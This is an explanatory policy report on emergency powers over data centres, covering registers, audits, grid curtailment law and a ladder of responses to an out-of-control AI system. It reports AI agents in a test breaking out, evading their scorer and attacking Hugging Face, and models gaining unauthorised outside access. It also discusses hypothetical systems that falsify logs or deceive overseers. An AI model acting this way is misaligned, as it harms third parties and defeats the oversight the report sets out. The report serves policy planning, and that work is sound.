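# Emergency powers over data centres: mapping, throttling, isolation, temporary nationalisation and phased shutdown

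## What a large data centre is, and why a government might restrict one

A data centre is a building or campus that houses servers and their power, cooling and network equipment. Hospitals, banks and public agencies keep their records and run their software in data centres, and AI companies fill the largest ones with accelerators, specialised chips for training and running their models. Emergency powers over data centres are the legal means by which a state could intervene in a facility while it is operating. Officials might slow its machines, cut its network links, disconnect its electricity, take over its management or ownership for a time, or order a shutdown in stages. They would first have to know where the facilities are, so the subject also includes mapping them.

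Few of these powers exist in law where AI is the reason for using them. Electricity regulators in some places can already make large customers cut their use during a shortage. But the US Congress has enacted no federal regime for stopping a dangerous AI system, as Perez explains in *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of how law halts things already running. Perez also examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. As of early December 2026, most of the measures people discuss under this heading are bills, voluntary company practices or ideas.

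### Inside the facility

The data hall, at the centre of the building, is a room of racks that hold the servers. The UK government's *Data centres*, a policy paper updated in March 2026, defines a data centre service as that hall plus its supporting systems for electricity supply, environmental control, security and resilience.

A large site takes electricity from the grid at high voltage, and transformers step it down before it reaches the racks. If the grid supply fails, batteries take over almost at once, but they last only minutes. Generators, mostly diesel, then start up and can run for as long as fuel deliveries continue. This backup power is meant to keep the machines running through a blackout, so cutting the grid supply may not stop them.

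Nearly all the electricity the servers draw turns into heat, which the cooling system has to remove continuously. Many sites use water for this. A medium-sized cooling system consumes about 110 million gallons a year and a large facility up to 5 million gallons a day, according to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a policy paper on protecting AI infrastructure. A cooling failure can damage or destroy hardware, so anyone shutting a site down has to keep the cooling running until the servers are off.

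Fibre-optic cables carry traffic in and out, usually along several routes, and a separate, much faster network connects the servers. Scheduling software assigns each job to particular machines, and can also pause a job, move it or hold the machines below full power. The building's owner may see only that a rack is drawing electricity, but the scheduler's records show whose work is running there.

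Engineers measure a data centre's size in megawatts. The UK's planned security rules start at 1 megawatt of computing equipment for most commercial sites and at 10 megawatts for sites that a company runs solely for its own use. AI facilities are far bigger. A typical one uses as much electricity as an estimated 100,000 households, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026).

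### Who controls which part

A government must decide whom to order, and one site may involve five separate parties. The utility supplies the electricity. The landlord, or colocation operator, owns the building, backup power and cooling, and rents out space. A cloud provider owns servers, in its own building or a landlord's, and rents out computing capacity. A model developer trains an AI system and holds its weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. The tenant runs software for its own business on rented capacity. Some companies fill several of these roles. Google, Microsoft and Amazon build data centres, run clouds in them and develop models.

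These parties can stop different things. A utility can disconnect a whole site but cannot stop just one customer's job. A landlord can cut the power or the cables to a room, and a cloud provider can close an account and stop the machines running under it. A developer can withdraw a model wherever it runs the model itself. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, using export-control powers, directed the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The order concerned access to the models, not the buildings that housed them. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, Perez recounts, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

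A developer cannot always control a system built from its model. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), describes a hypothetical case in which a mid-sized firm licenses a model, retrains it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a colocation data centre. The licence governs what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the retrained system or the hardware, so an order to the developer would achieve nothing. The firm does not notice anything wrong because the system supplies it with falsified logs.

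The effect of a restriction also depends on whether the machines are training a model or serving one. Training produces the model and can occupy thousands of accelerators working in step for a long time. Serving, also called inference, runs the finished model for users. Halting a training run delays the developer, who can normally resume from a saved copy of the half-trained model, whereas halting serving cuts off every user at once. Serving also needs much less compute than training, so, as Colgan and colleagues point out, the sites that can run a given system are more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have produced it. A rule written for the giant training campuses would miss many of the places where a dangerous model could operate. Powerful systems also run on many computers at once, so there is no single point at which to switch one off (Axios, *The scramble to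 build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026).

### Four kinds of emergency

In a power shortage, demand threatens to exceed what the grid can supply, and the grid operator needs large customers to use less electricity for some hours. A partial cut is usually enough, and the data centre can choose which computing jobs to postpone, since the choice makes no difference to the grid. AI facilities are well suited to this because they are so large that one site can offer as much relief as a whole town.

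If a human attacker or an AI system acting on its own misuses the machines, the response must be more exact, because somebody has to find and stop the particular computing job and any copies. Policy writers call the AI case "loss of control". Colgan and colleagues use the definition in RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results.

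An incident in July 2026 came close to this. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its models with reduced safeguards. By Perez's account, some 1,200 AI agents (copies of a model that act on their own over many steps) were supposed to work separately. They found a way to communicate, broke out to the open internet and tried to evade the automated scorer that graded them. About 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Until then, an official who wanted to shut down the machines running the agents would not have known which company to call.

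*AI models are escaping their cages*, an opinion piece from Rep. Lieu's office, reports that Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three occasions since April on which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies. OpenAI's agents had exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, while an outside vendor had mistakenly given Anthropic's models a connection. None of these incidents required a government to shut a data centre, and it remains unproven that an AI system would ever make that necessary. They do show that agents can attack third parties before their developer realises it.

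Physical attack or war reduces capacity. On 1 March 2026 Iran's Revolutionary Guard struck three Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain with drones, in what the American Security Project calls the first publicly confirmed military attack on AI-capable data centres. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) also cites Ukrainian drone strikes on the Russian online retailer Wildberries. After such a strike the urgent task is failover, the transfer of services to another site. If too little capacity is left, a government may also want to decide who can use it. The American Security Project recommends fully duplicating power, cooling and hardware in separate regions, but notes that demand for AI compute already exceeds supply, which leaves little spare for emergencies.

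An operator can also fail without a hostile act. In July 2022, two data centres serving one National Health Service trust in England broke down in a heatwave. The UK government says the failure disabled most clinical IT systems at three hospitals and cost the trust £1.4 million in unplanned technology spending. Insolvency could have a similar effect if nobody paid the staff or the electricity bill. In such cases, officials need a way to keep the site running or move its work elsewhere, and a power to order a shutdown does not help.

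### What "critical" status brings

Governments have so far worried mostly about attacks on data centres and breakdowns in them, and they usually respond by designating the centres critical infrastructure. The lawyer Cook explains in *Data centres given Critical National Infrastructure status in UK* that the British designation covers things whose loss could do major harm to essential public services, national security, defence or the functioning of the state. The UK gave data centres this status on 12 September 2024. According to the government's announcement that day, *Data centres to be given massive boost and protections from cyber criminals*, the status brought a team of senior officials to watch for threats, priority access to the National Cyber Security Centre and help coordinating the emergency services. It also covers the cloud companies that use the buildings.

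It did not bring obligations. Eighteen months later the sector still had no minimum requirements for cyber security or resilience, according to the UK government's policy paper. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as the paper describes it, would make operators register with the communications regulator Ofcom, manage their risks and report serious incidents. Ofcom could inspect premises, fine operators and order interim security measures if an operator fails to comply. The stated aim of these duties is to keep services running. An interim measure might require an operator to take equipment offline, but that would fall well short of a general power to shut down a site.

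The United States divides its critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, each with a lead federal agency, and AI data centres have no sector of their own. The American Security Project proposed in June 2026 to make them the 17th. In August, Johnson reported, the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a broader sector that would also include advanced models, their weights and the chip industry, with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency as its lead. Both remain proposals; MeriTalk's *CISA Taps Brian Mazanec to Lead Infrastructure Security Division* still counted 16 sectors in November.

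Designation would give the industry incident response, security software and threat intelligence, often for free. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told Johnson that he expected advanced models to gain the status one day, but that agencies would fight over who should lead. A power to stop a site would need a separate legal basis. Such a power would also be in some tension with designation, because critical status treats an interruption as the harm to prevent, and an operator facing a shutdown order could cite the status as a reason to keep running.

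### Pauses on new construction

The restrictions that drew most public attention in 2026 concern data centres that do not exist yet. On 14 July, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed an executive order, now in force, that pauses some data centre construction. *'I wouldn't call it panic'* (Long and Webb, 2026) describes it as the first state-level pause in the country. The order has the state's environment department hold back certain permits to build or expand sites of 50 megawatts or more while another agency completes a statewide environmental review, according to the law firm summary *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (DLA Piper, 2026). Applications that were already complete go ahead, and the order does not cover local permits. *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (WXXI News, 2026) reports that the pause lasts a year and that 30 applications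 were pending in late October.

In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause new data centres nationwide. The Los Angeles Times judged it unlikely to advance. Long and Webb found that lawmakers in 15 states had introduced moratorium bills by mid-July, but no governor had signed one.

The order affects an operator already running a 200-megawatt site in New York only if it wants to expand. Such a pause works through permits, over months, and gives officials no control over installed machines when something goes wrong. It is planning policy rather than an emergency power, though it may limit how many large sites a state has to deal with later.

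### A ladder of responses

Colgan and colleagues describe six levels of possible response to an out-of-control AI system on machines already in operation. Each level involves a different actor and can fail in a different way.

| Rung | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
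| 2. Voluntary network disconnection and cancelling of credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The system holds accounts or passwords that no human knows about |
| 3. Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
| 4. Shutdown of the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
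| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, colocation operator | Many private parties must act, one missed path is a problem, and the legal authority is untested or ill-suited |
| 6. Disconnection from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site going, or the system uses compute abroad |

Grid disconnection is the last resort because it is the least precise and most disruptive response. It becomes relevant when a developer cannot or will not act, when the AI system has turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against the developer, or when people cannot agree in time that control has been lost. Colgan and colleagues stress that a capable system could cause these failures by deceiving or coercing the people in charge, so the failures may not be independent. Even without deception, people seem likely to disagree about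 when to act, since RAND found that companies' published safety frameworks do not share a consistent approach to escalation.

Some evidence suggests that the technical means to stop AI systems are lacking, as well as the legal authority. Perez had two language models code 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and they found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80 per cent of them. Where a stop had been possible but absent, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and AI agents. The proportions deserve some caution because language models did the coding, but the split supports considering the engineering and the law of each emergency measure together.

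The ladder covers only US domestic authority and one kind of emergency, and by its own account it would be of little use against a system able to move to new machines faster than people can issue an order. It has no rung for running a site at reduced power or for putting a site under public control while it keeps operating, though governments might want to do either. The order of the rungs also depends on the emergency. In a power shortage, the grid operator, who comes last in the table, acts first.

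## Finding, registering and auditing large compute facilities

An official who orders a data centre to be slowed, isolated or stopped needs to know who can carry out the order and roughly what else will stop. Neither Britain nor the United States keeps a national record that shows both. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 13* (2026) records Ben Spencer, an opposition technology spokesman, telling a Commons committee in February 2026 that the government had "limited information about the data centre sector". CNA's *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use* reports that a month later Tristan Abbey, head of the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), called data centres an important part of the economy "that we don't have a lot of visibility into".

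### What officials need to know

Much of the information already exists, but different organisations hold it.

| Information | Use in an emergency | Who holds it today |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Sending inspectors or engineers, finding the substation that feeds the site | Planning authorities, utility |
| Operator | Addressing an order and reaching a person at any hour | The operator, utility |
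| Tenants | Finding out whose work is running | Landlord for rented rooms, cloud provider for rented machines |
| Power capacity | Judging the size of the site and the effect of cutting it off | Utility, grid operator |
| Backup power | Estimating how long the site would run without the grid | The operator, and environmental regulators that license generators |
| Chips | Judging whether the site could train or serve a large model | Owner of the hardware, chip makers and distributors |
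| Network links | Knowing which cables or connections to cut | The operator, telecoms carriers |
| Dependent services | Deciding whether an interruption is tolerable and whom to warn | Customers, each for its own services |

Power capacity is the easiest item to collect, because a utility has to study a large connection before supplying it. Dependent services are much harder to trace. Suppose a hospital buys a records system from a software company, which rents machines from a cloud provider, which rents a data hall from a landlord. Each company may know only its own customers, and the hospital may not know which building holds its records. To find out whether cutting power to the hall would affect a hospital, an official might have to question all four.

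### Registers in force and in draft

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would create a register of data centre operators. Under clause 13, an operator would have three months from designation to give its regulator its name, address, contact details and the names of its directors, and seven days to report any change. Spencer noted that other essential services have no equivalent duty. A government amendment made Ofcom solely responsible for the sector. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, the duties would also bind foreign operators that provide data centre services in the UK. Fines for the most serious breaches of the regime could reach £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

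The bill's size thresholds are 1 megawatt for standalone sites that serve outside customers and 10 megawatts for enterprise sites, which a company runs for itself. Both reflect the bill's focus on keeping services running. The law firm Gowling WLG explains that the enterprise threshold is higher because an outage at a smaller enterprise site is less likely to affect services that many people rely on. The thresholds are sensible for outages but don't measure what the machines can do, so an AI developer training models for internal use on 9 megawatts of equipment could fall outside the register.

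Cloud companies would register separately with the Information Commission, which would have to share its register with the intelligence agency GCHQ. Matching a building to the cloud service running inside it could therefore require checking both registers. Microsoft wants the bill to exclude data centres that serve only as infrastructure for another regulated service, because otherwise a cloud company might have to meet two sets of duties for the same operation. If Parliament agreed, Ofcom's register could omit some very large data centres. Either way, basic entries would give only directory details, with no list of chips, tenants or generators, though Ofcom could request more information and carry out inspections.

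The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive already requires operators with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report each year to an EU database on their energy and water use, waste heat and other measures of energy performance. These figures would help an official judge a site's size, but the official could learn little from them about what its computers are doing.

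In the United States, national data collection has relied on surveys. In 2024 the Energy Information Administration (EIA) used emergency authority to survey cryptocurrency miners, then halted the work after two companies sued and called it rushed and invasive. It was more cautious in March 2026, when it launched three pilot studies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, D.C. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies and planned to ask each about electricity use, server metrics and backup power for at least one data centre. Companies could decline to answer because the clearance for the pilots required responses to be voluntary, according to a Department of Energy (2026) letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren.

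On 27 November the EIA proposed a permanent annual survey, Form EIA-872, for every data centre designed for at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment. It expects 1,400 filings a year, each taking a little under nine hours, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The public can comment until 26 January 2027, and the White House budget office must still approve the form. The EIA did not specify in its notice whether companies would have to reply.

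Even a compulsory version of the survey would be a poor way to map data centres for emergency use. Each survey would collect figures for the previous year, so a site that opened in January 2027 would first report in 2028. The EIA would also publish only aggregates, under a confidentiality statute that generally limits identifiable answers to statistical uses unless the respondent consents, so an official probably could not use the form to find a particular building's owner. *Information is Power* (2026), a paper from the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), traces the EIA's origins to the energy supply restrictions of the 1970s and argues for more federal reporting now that demand is straining the grid. That argument supports collecting better planning data, but a register for emergency orders would need different rules on who may see the entries.

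PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., proposed a registry of its largest customers. *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* (Aton, 2026) reported in July that the plan would also allow power cuts to large users during shortages. Federal regulators rejected the curtailment rules but kept the registry, which PJM was due to open on 12 October, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. Utilities must report any customer that uses 50 megawatts or more at one site.

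The registry covers both existing and new sites. According to Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*, it records each site's location, its demand in megawatts and whether it brings its own electricity supply. PJM planned to share these entries with states because it cannot cut off individual customers itself. In November it asked regulators to let it also use the registry as a baseline of current service for studying any customer's request for more. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026) reports that PJM requested a date of 16 March 2027 for the first of the changes.

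These records define a site differently. PJM adds up a customer's demand at all connection points within a one-mile radius, according to Data Center Frontier's *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation*, so an operator cannot stay below 50 megawatts by splitting one campus among several meters. The EIA form would cover campuses whose buildings share power and cooling, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. The research organisation Epoch AI groups buildings that have a common operator or hardware owner and usually stand less than 10 kilometres apart. Epoch could therefore count two 40-megawatt buildings three miles apart as one data centre, while PJM's registry could omit both. Anyone combining the sources would need to give each building its own identifier.

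### Maps made from outside

A government without a register could start from public evidence. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers find a site through news reports, satellite images or earlier work, then study commercial satellite images, permits and company disclosures. They use models to estimate the site's power capacity, computing capacity and cost.

Epoch's researchers get much of their evidence on a data centre's power from its cooling equipment, since the heat has to leave the building. They identify the type of cooling, count the units around the building or on its roof, and measure the fans. But the same fan removes different amounts of heat at different speeds, and the team told TechSpot that its capacity estimates can vary by as much as a factor of two for this reason. The estimates are accurate enough to distinguish a large campus from a small one, but too rough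 to show whether an operator has added a few thousand accelerators.

Permits can provide details that a photograph doesn't. Ungovr's *Data Center Data Sources*, the source list for a public database, includes air permits, backup generator registrations and environmental reviews in California. Generator records matter for emergency planning because they indicate whether a site could keep running if its grid power were cut.

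Outsiders cannot easily repeat all of this work. According to FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, Epoch publishes its method but does not explain in detail how to read the images, while the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its own satellite-based model to companies. A government could buy such a model or train its own analysts to help check a register. An unregistered campus with rows of new cooling units would stand out, but a few racks in an ordinary office building would be much harder to spot.

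National estimates of electricity use cannot replace a map of sites. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, estimate that data centres could use 11.8 per cent of US electricity by 2030, with a range of 9.5 to 15.3 per cent. They base this on planned shipments of computing equipment, the electricity each device uses and simulations of cooling. The estimate may help with planning power stations, but it would not help an official locate a data centre being used for an attack.

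### What electricity use reveals about computing

A meter gives a better measure of size than a satellite image, and an auditor can use it to test an operator's declared inventory. The most electricity the declared machines could use is roughly

*maximum draw = number of accelerators × power per accelerator × overhead*

where the power figure includes each accelerator's share of its server and network equipment, and the overhead covers cooling and electrical losses. Take an operator that declares 50,000 accelerators at 1.5 kilowatts each, with an overhead of 1.2. The site should draw no more than 90 megawatts. If the meter shows 130, something undeclared is using the other 40, which would be enough for about 22,000 more accelerators.

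A reading above the maximum means that the inventory or one of the assumptions is wrong, but a reading below it proves little, because machines may be idle, and undeclared machines could be running in place of declared ones that are switched off. Electricity from on-site generators may also bypass the utility's meter, so the auditor has to measure it separately.

A site's pattern of electricity use can suggest what type of work it does. In a large training run, thousands of accelerators calculate and pause together, so the site's demand can swing within seconds while its average stays high day and night. Demand from serving users tends to follow their daily habits. But a meter that records every 15 minutes averages out the quick swings, batteries or filler calculations can smooth them, and a site that does both kinds of work shows a mixture of the two patterns.

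Electricity data cannot show what a model is doing. An AI agent breaking into a company may use the same amount of power as one repairing that company's software. A small job would not stand out either, because a server with eight accelerators uses perhaps 10 to 15 kilowatts, less than 0.02 per cent of the load at a 90-megawatt site. A grid operator can manage a power shortage knowing only a site's load and telephone number, but in an AI emergency those would at best identify the site, and someone would still have to trace the system to particular machines.

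### Auditing a site

A full audit of a data centre's readiness for emergency orders is still an idea, though existing proposals include parts of it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists measures that governments might need for a coordinated halt to dangerous AI work. The institute wants governments to be able to impose such a halt, but the inspections and chip tracking listed in the paper would also be useful for more limited orders.

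An auditor would compare the operator's list of accelerators and serial numbers with sales records, open a random selection of racks, and then check the total against metered electricity use. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to tracking shipments or inspecting inventories. They give chips that securely report their own location the lowest grade, which is for measures that lack even a working prototype. The grades are preliminary, but they suggest that a government could start with paperwork and site visits. The paper urges an early start on international tracking, which will become harder with delay.

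Next the auditor would classify the work, starting with the scheduler's records. Network measurements offer a separate check, because training needs heavy traffic between servers, whereas serving exchanges requests and answers with the outside. Using both sources guards against falsified logs like those in Colgan and colleagues' hypothetical case. Barnett and colleagues warn that software monitoring may be easier to subvert than other methods, and they give it a low grade for readiness. They rate data-centre-level monitoring highly, but that rating covers workload classification together with chip kill switches and limits on network connections, so it is weak evidence that classification alone would work.

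Tracing dependent services takes more negotiation. The auditor could ask each tenant which essential services it supports, how long each service could be interrupted and where that service would move. Cloud providers would have to put the same questions to their customers. The Mondaq briefing already advises operators to map the links between their computing, building-control and physical security systems, and to decide before an incident what they can isolate and how quickly. It also recommends rehearsing failover and measuring the result. The auditor should ask for those measurements, because a contracted backup site may not have room when several customers need it at once.

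The last step is to send a test order. An official would call the registered contact without warning, perhaps at night, and time how long it took to reach someone with authority to act. That person would have to verify the caller, because otherwise an attacker could easily stop the site with a forged order. Staff would then stop or disconnect a small group of test machines while the auditor confirmed this from the power and network readings. A change of tenant, network route or night manager could make the results out of date, so the contact test would need repeating more often than the hardware count.

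### Small sites, confidential work and the register as a target

Thresholds set in megawatts can miss sites that serve large models. One megawatt powers about 670 accelerators at 1.5 kilowatts each. A copy of a large model may need only a few dozen or fewer, so a site too small for the British register or the American survey could still run many copies. Lowering the threshold would catch more sites but also create many more filings to check. Gowling WLG says the UK government may adjust its thresholds as the industry or the risks change, but the bill covers only dedicated facilities, so small server rooms would stay outside it whatever the threshold.

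Officials could track chips as well as buildings. They can use sales records to find buyers whose electricity use would not attract attention, and cloud providers' accounts to identify customers who rent machines without owning any. Both sources omit some resold hardware and some machines abroad.

Confidentiality is a stronger objection to auditing than to registration. A tenant's workload may contain medical records or an unreleased model, and the landlord may have promised not to look at it. An audit can avoid much of this problem by recording only the type of workload, such as training, serving or ordinary business software. Asking customers to declare how they will use computing power has some precedent. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's electricity company, has a separate rate category for cryptocurrency mining and can impose different costs on a customer who requested power for another purpose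 and then used it for mining.

However, knowing the category of work gives limited warning of an attack. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a register that listed the work as testing would have been correct. The detailed logs would matter more once an attack had begun. The provider could keep them and hand over the relevant part on a lawful order, without routine inspections of other customers' work.

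A central register would also interest spies, saboteurs and possibly an AI system trying to avoid interruption. Keeping the largest sites' locations secret would achieve little. Iran struck Amazon's data centres in the Gulf without needing a British or American register, and Epoch AI's *Overview* offers its database of major AI sites as a free download. A file that combined cable routes, fuel reserves and the hospitals that depend on each site would be far more dangerous than a list of locations, because an attacker could use it to choose which site to hit and how to make the damage last.

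Governments could reduce that risk by dividing the information. Emergency officials would hold locations and contacts, while operators would keep the cable plans and lists of dependent services ready to hand over on request. This would protect the details in normal times but make them slower to obtain in a crisis. An unreachable or compromised operator could not supply them at all, so the government would need a second copy of the most important records, kept offline and under separate control.

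## How electricity rules already curtail data centres

Emergency powers over data centres are most developed in electricity. A 2025 Texas law requires utilities to be able to cut off large new customers in a severe shortage. Since January 2026, the US Department of Energy has issued short-lived orders that let grid operators move data centres onto their own generators. Both measures come late in the sequence operators follow in any shortage, after they have tried to buy or save enough electricity by other means.

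### From market prices to load shedding

Supply and demand on a grid have to match second by second. If demand exceeds supply, the grid's frequency drops, and power stations may disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse. Operators therefore keep reserves, such as generators that can raise their output quickly. An emergency usually begins when operators forecast a shortage of reserves, well before any customer loses power.

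Rising prices then bring in generators that are too expensive to run on ordinary days. During a heatwave in early July 2026, spot prices in the part of PJM's territory with the most data centres rose above $2,500 per megawatt-hour, compared with about $40 normally, according to The Straits Times' *Eastern US power grid operator orders emergency curbs*. Congested power lines accounted for much of the increase. PJM also called up standby plants and warned neighbouring grids that it might cut its exports to them.

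If that is not enough, the operator turns to paid reductions, known as demand response. Customers sign up in advance, receive payments, and must cut their use when the operator calls. On the evening of 2 July, PJM suddenly lost generation while demand was near 163 gigawatts, close to its record of 165.6, but no outages followed. The next day, it used demand response from industrial and residential customers to build up reserves before the evening peak.

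Operators signal how serious a shortage has become through Energy Emergency Alerts. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes binding standards for the grid, defines three levels. PJM's *Notice Regarding Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure* (2026) describes how one regional operator uses them. PJM issues level 1 a day ahead, when it expects to need all its generators. At level 2, it calls on demand response and asks the public to use less electricity. At level 3, it is about to disconnect customers who never agreed to be interrupted, or has already begun. Operators can skip levels, but the standard quoted in the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-01* requires them to use every available generator and all their contracted reductions in demand before they request level 3.

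In load shedding, the operator tells each utility how many megawatts to disconnect. The utility opens switches on local lines, often in rotation so that no district stays dark for long. Utilities generally try to spare lines that serve hospitals, emergency services and waterworks. Very large customers may also keep their power, because many connect to the high-voltage transmission network, while the switches are on the smaller lines that feed neighbourhoods. Travis Kavulla of the power company NRG told Utility Dive that millions of Texas households lost power during Winter Storm Uri in February 2021 while nearby industrial sites kept running. The Department of Energy puts the storm's death toll at over 200.

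### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas legislators wanted large customers to take a share of such cuts, which an official analysis by the Texas Legislature describes as a way to protect households from outages. Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, applies in the territory of the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid.

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* requires a utility that serves a customer at transmission voltage to have a protocol for curtailing that customer during firm load shedding, when the grid is so short of power that ordinary customers face disconnection. The utility must ensure that any necessary equipment is in place before the customer connects, and must confer with the customer, as far as is feasible, to coordinate the cut. The provision does not let a utility disconnect a data centre because electricity is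 expensive or because somebody is misusing the computers.

The duty covers loads connected after 31 December 2025. Utility Dive gives a threshold of 75 megawatts, but the enacted subsection does not contain that figure. Read literally, the subsection would also cover a 40-megawatt data centre supplied at transmission voltage. An analysis by the Texas Legislature uses the phrase "large load customers", which may explain the discrepancy.

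The subsection exempts industrial customers that Texas law classes as critical loads and natural gas facilities that the state has designated as critical. Many power stations burn gas, so cutting off electricity to a gas facility could worsen the shortage. Storing hospital records does not qualify a data centre for an exemption.

The 75-megawatt threshold does apply to a separate power over backup generators. This power covers customers who request a new or expanded connection above that size, though the Public Utility Commission of Texas may set a lower threshold. These customers must tell their utility about on-site generators that cannot export to the grid and can meet at least half of the site's demand. In an emergency, once ERCOT has used all its available market services except those that steady the grid's frequency, it can have the utility require the customer to either run the generators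 or curtail load. The wording appears to let the customer choose between the two.

ERCOT can use this power before load shedding begins. It decides at what point before or during an energy emergency it may warn customers, and the bill requires only "reasonable notice". The provision does not authorise sites to breach emissions limits, so a site that had used up its permitted generator hours would have to reduce its consumption. ERCOT must also count the reduction in grid demand as load shedding when it adjusts market prices. Otherwise the forced cut would make electricity look more plentiful than it was, and the price could fall when generation was most needed.

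The bill's voluntary programme is meant to reduce demand before an emergency starts. ERCOT must develop a competitive service in which customers with demand of at least 75 megawatts offer to cut their use for payment. They get at least 24 hours' notice and then stay curtailed until the alert ends or they can safely resume normal use. Customers who already cut back when wholesale prices rise cannot take part, presumably because Texas would be paying for reductions it would get anyway. Customers who sell the grid another reliability service cannot take part either.

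Kavulla thinks data centres with billions of dollars' worth of sensitive equipment will not join without the notice period. He told Utility Dive that take-up was still uncertain because some operators sounded open to reducing their load or switching to generators, while others had resisted. Aurora Energy Research, a consultancy, estimated in 2025 that up to half of the 35 gigawatts of data centre capacity it expected in ERCOT by 2030 could provide some emergency support.

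Senate Bill 6 is law, but much of it requires the commission and ERCOT to write rules. The commission opened Project No. 58317 for this work on 30 June 2025, according to the law firm McGuireWoods' summary, *Texas Senate Bill 6 Significantly Expands Regulatory Oversight Over Large Loads*. The bill leaves the rule-makers to decide when ERCOT may warn sites about their generators, what counts as reasonable notice and in which periods the paid programme will run. They have less freedom over existing facilities, because a data centre that was already operating when the bill passed and never expands falls outside both compulsory provisions.

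### Federal orders for backup generators

PJM gets its authority to move data centres onto backup power from temporary orders under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. This section, which dates from 1935, lets the Secretary of Energy respond to a war or an emergency by requiring temporary connections between facilities, and by requiring whatever generation, delivery or transmission of electricity will best meet the need.

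For decades the department used the section sparingly, often to let power stations exceed pollution limits during a storm or heatwave. It issued 21 orders between 1977 and 2024 and 61 in the next two years, according to The National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE*. Some recent orders keep old power stations open. Others apply the section to customers' backup generators, a use that the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) describes as seemingly novel.

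That use began with Winter Storm Fern. On 22 January 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked grid operators to be ready to call on backup generation at data centres and other large sites (Department of Energy, *Energy Secretary Prepares to Unleash Backup Generation Ahead of Winter Storm Fern*, 2026). ERCOT requested an order two days later and received it the same evening. Seven grid operators obtained such orders during the storm and the cold weather that followed.

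ERCOT's order allowed it to direct backup generators and batteries to operate as a last resort, just before or during a level 3 alert. The order exempted equipment that served critical needs, such as hospitals, emergency call centres, air traffic control and water treatment. If ERCOT used this authority, it had to send the department a list of the generators within a day.

Section 202(c) does not expressly mention a customer's consumption. The department reduces a data centre's demand indirectly, by having its backup generators run, so an order would have little effect on a site without them. The federal power goes further than the Texas provision in one respect, because it protects anyone who has to break an environmental rule to comply, according to the National Law Review. An operator can therefore call on generators that would otherwise have reached their permitted limit.

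PJM would contact data centres through intermediaries. Under its January notice, PJM would tell the companies that own the transmission lines how much relief it expects. Those companies would work through local distribution companies and electricity suppliers, and each customer's usual account representative would then make contact. PJM would declare level 3 only after hearing that the transmission owners had tried to reach the data centres. Because levels 2 and 3 can follow each other quickly, the notice encourages data centres to watch PJM's public alerts themselves.

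On 24 June, PJM's members approved permanent procedures for warning large customers and then directing them to bring backup power online within 15 minutes. PJM's *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)* (2026), sent three days later, set the threshold at 50 megawatts for each connection point. PJM also asked the department to make clear that utilities could disconnect a site from the grid to carry out the order. The extension that the department issued on 3 July allowed PJM to call on utilities "as needed" but did not mention disconnection, so it is uncertain whether a utility could disconnect a data centre that refused to comply.

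### Whether a grid operator has used the power

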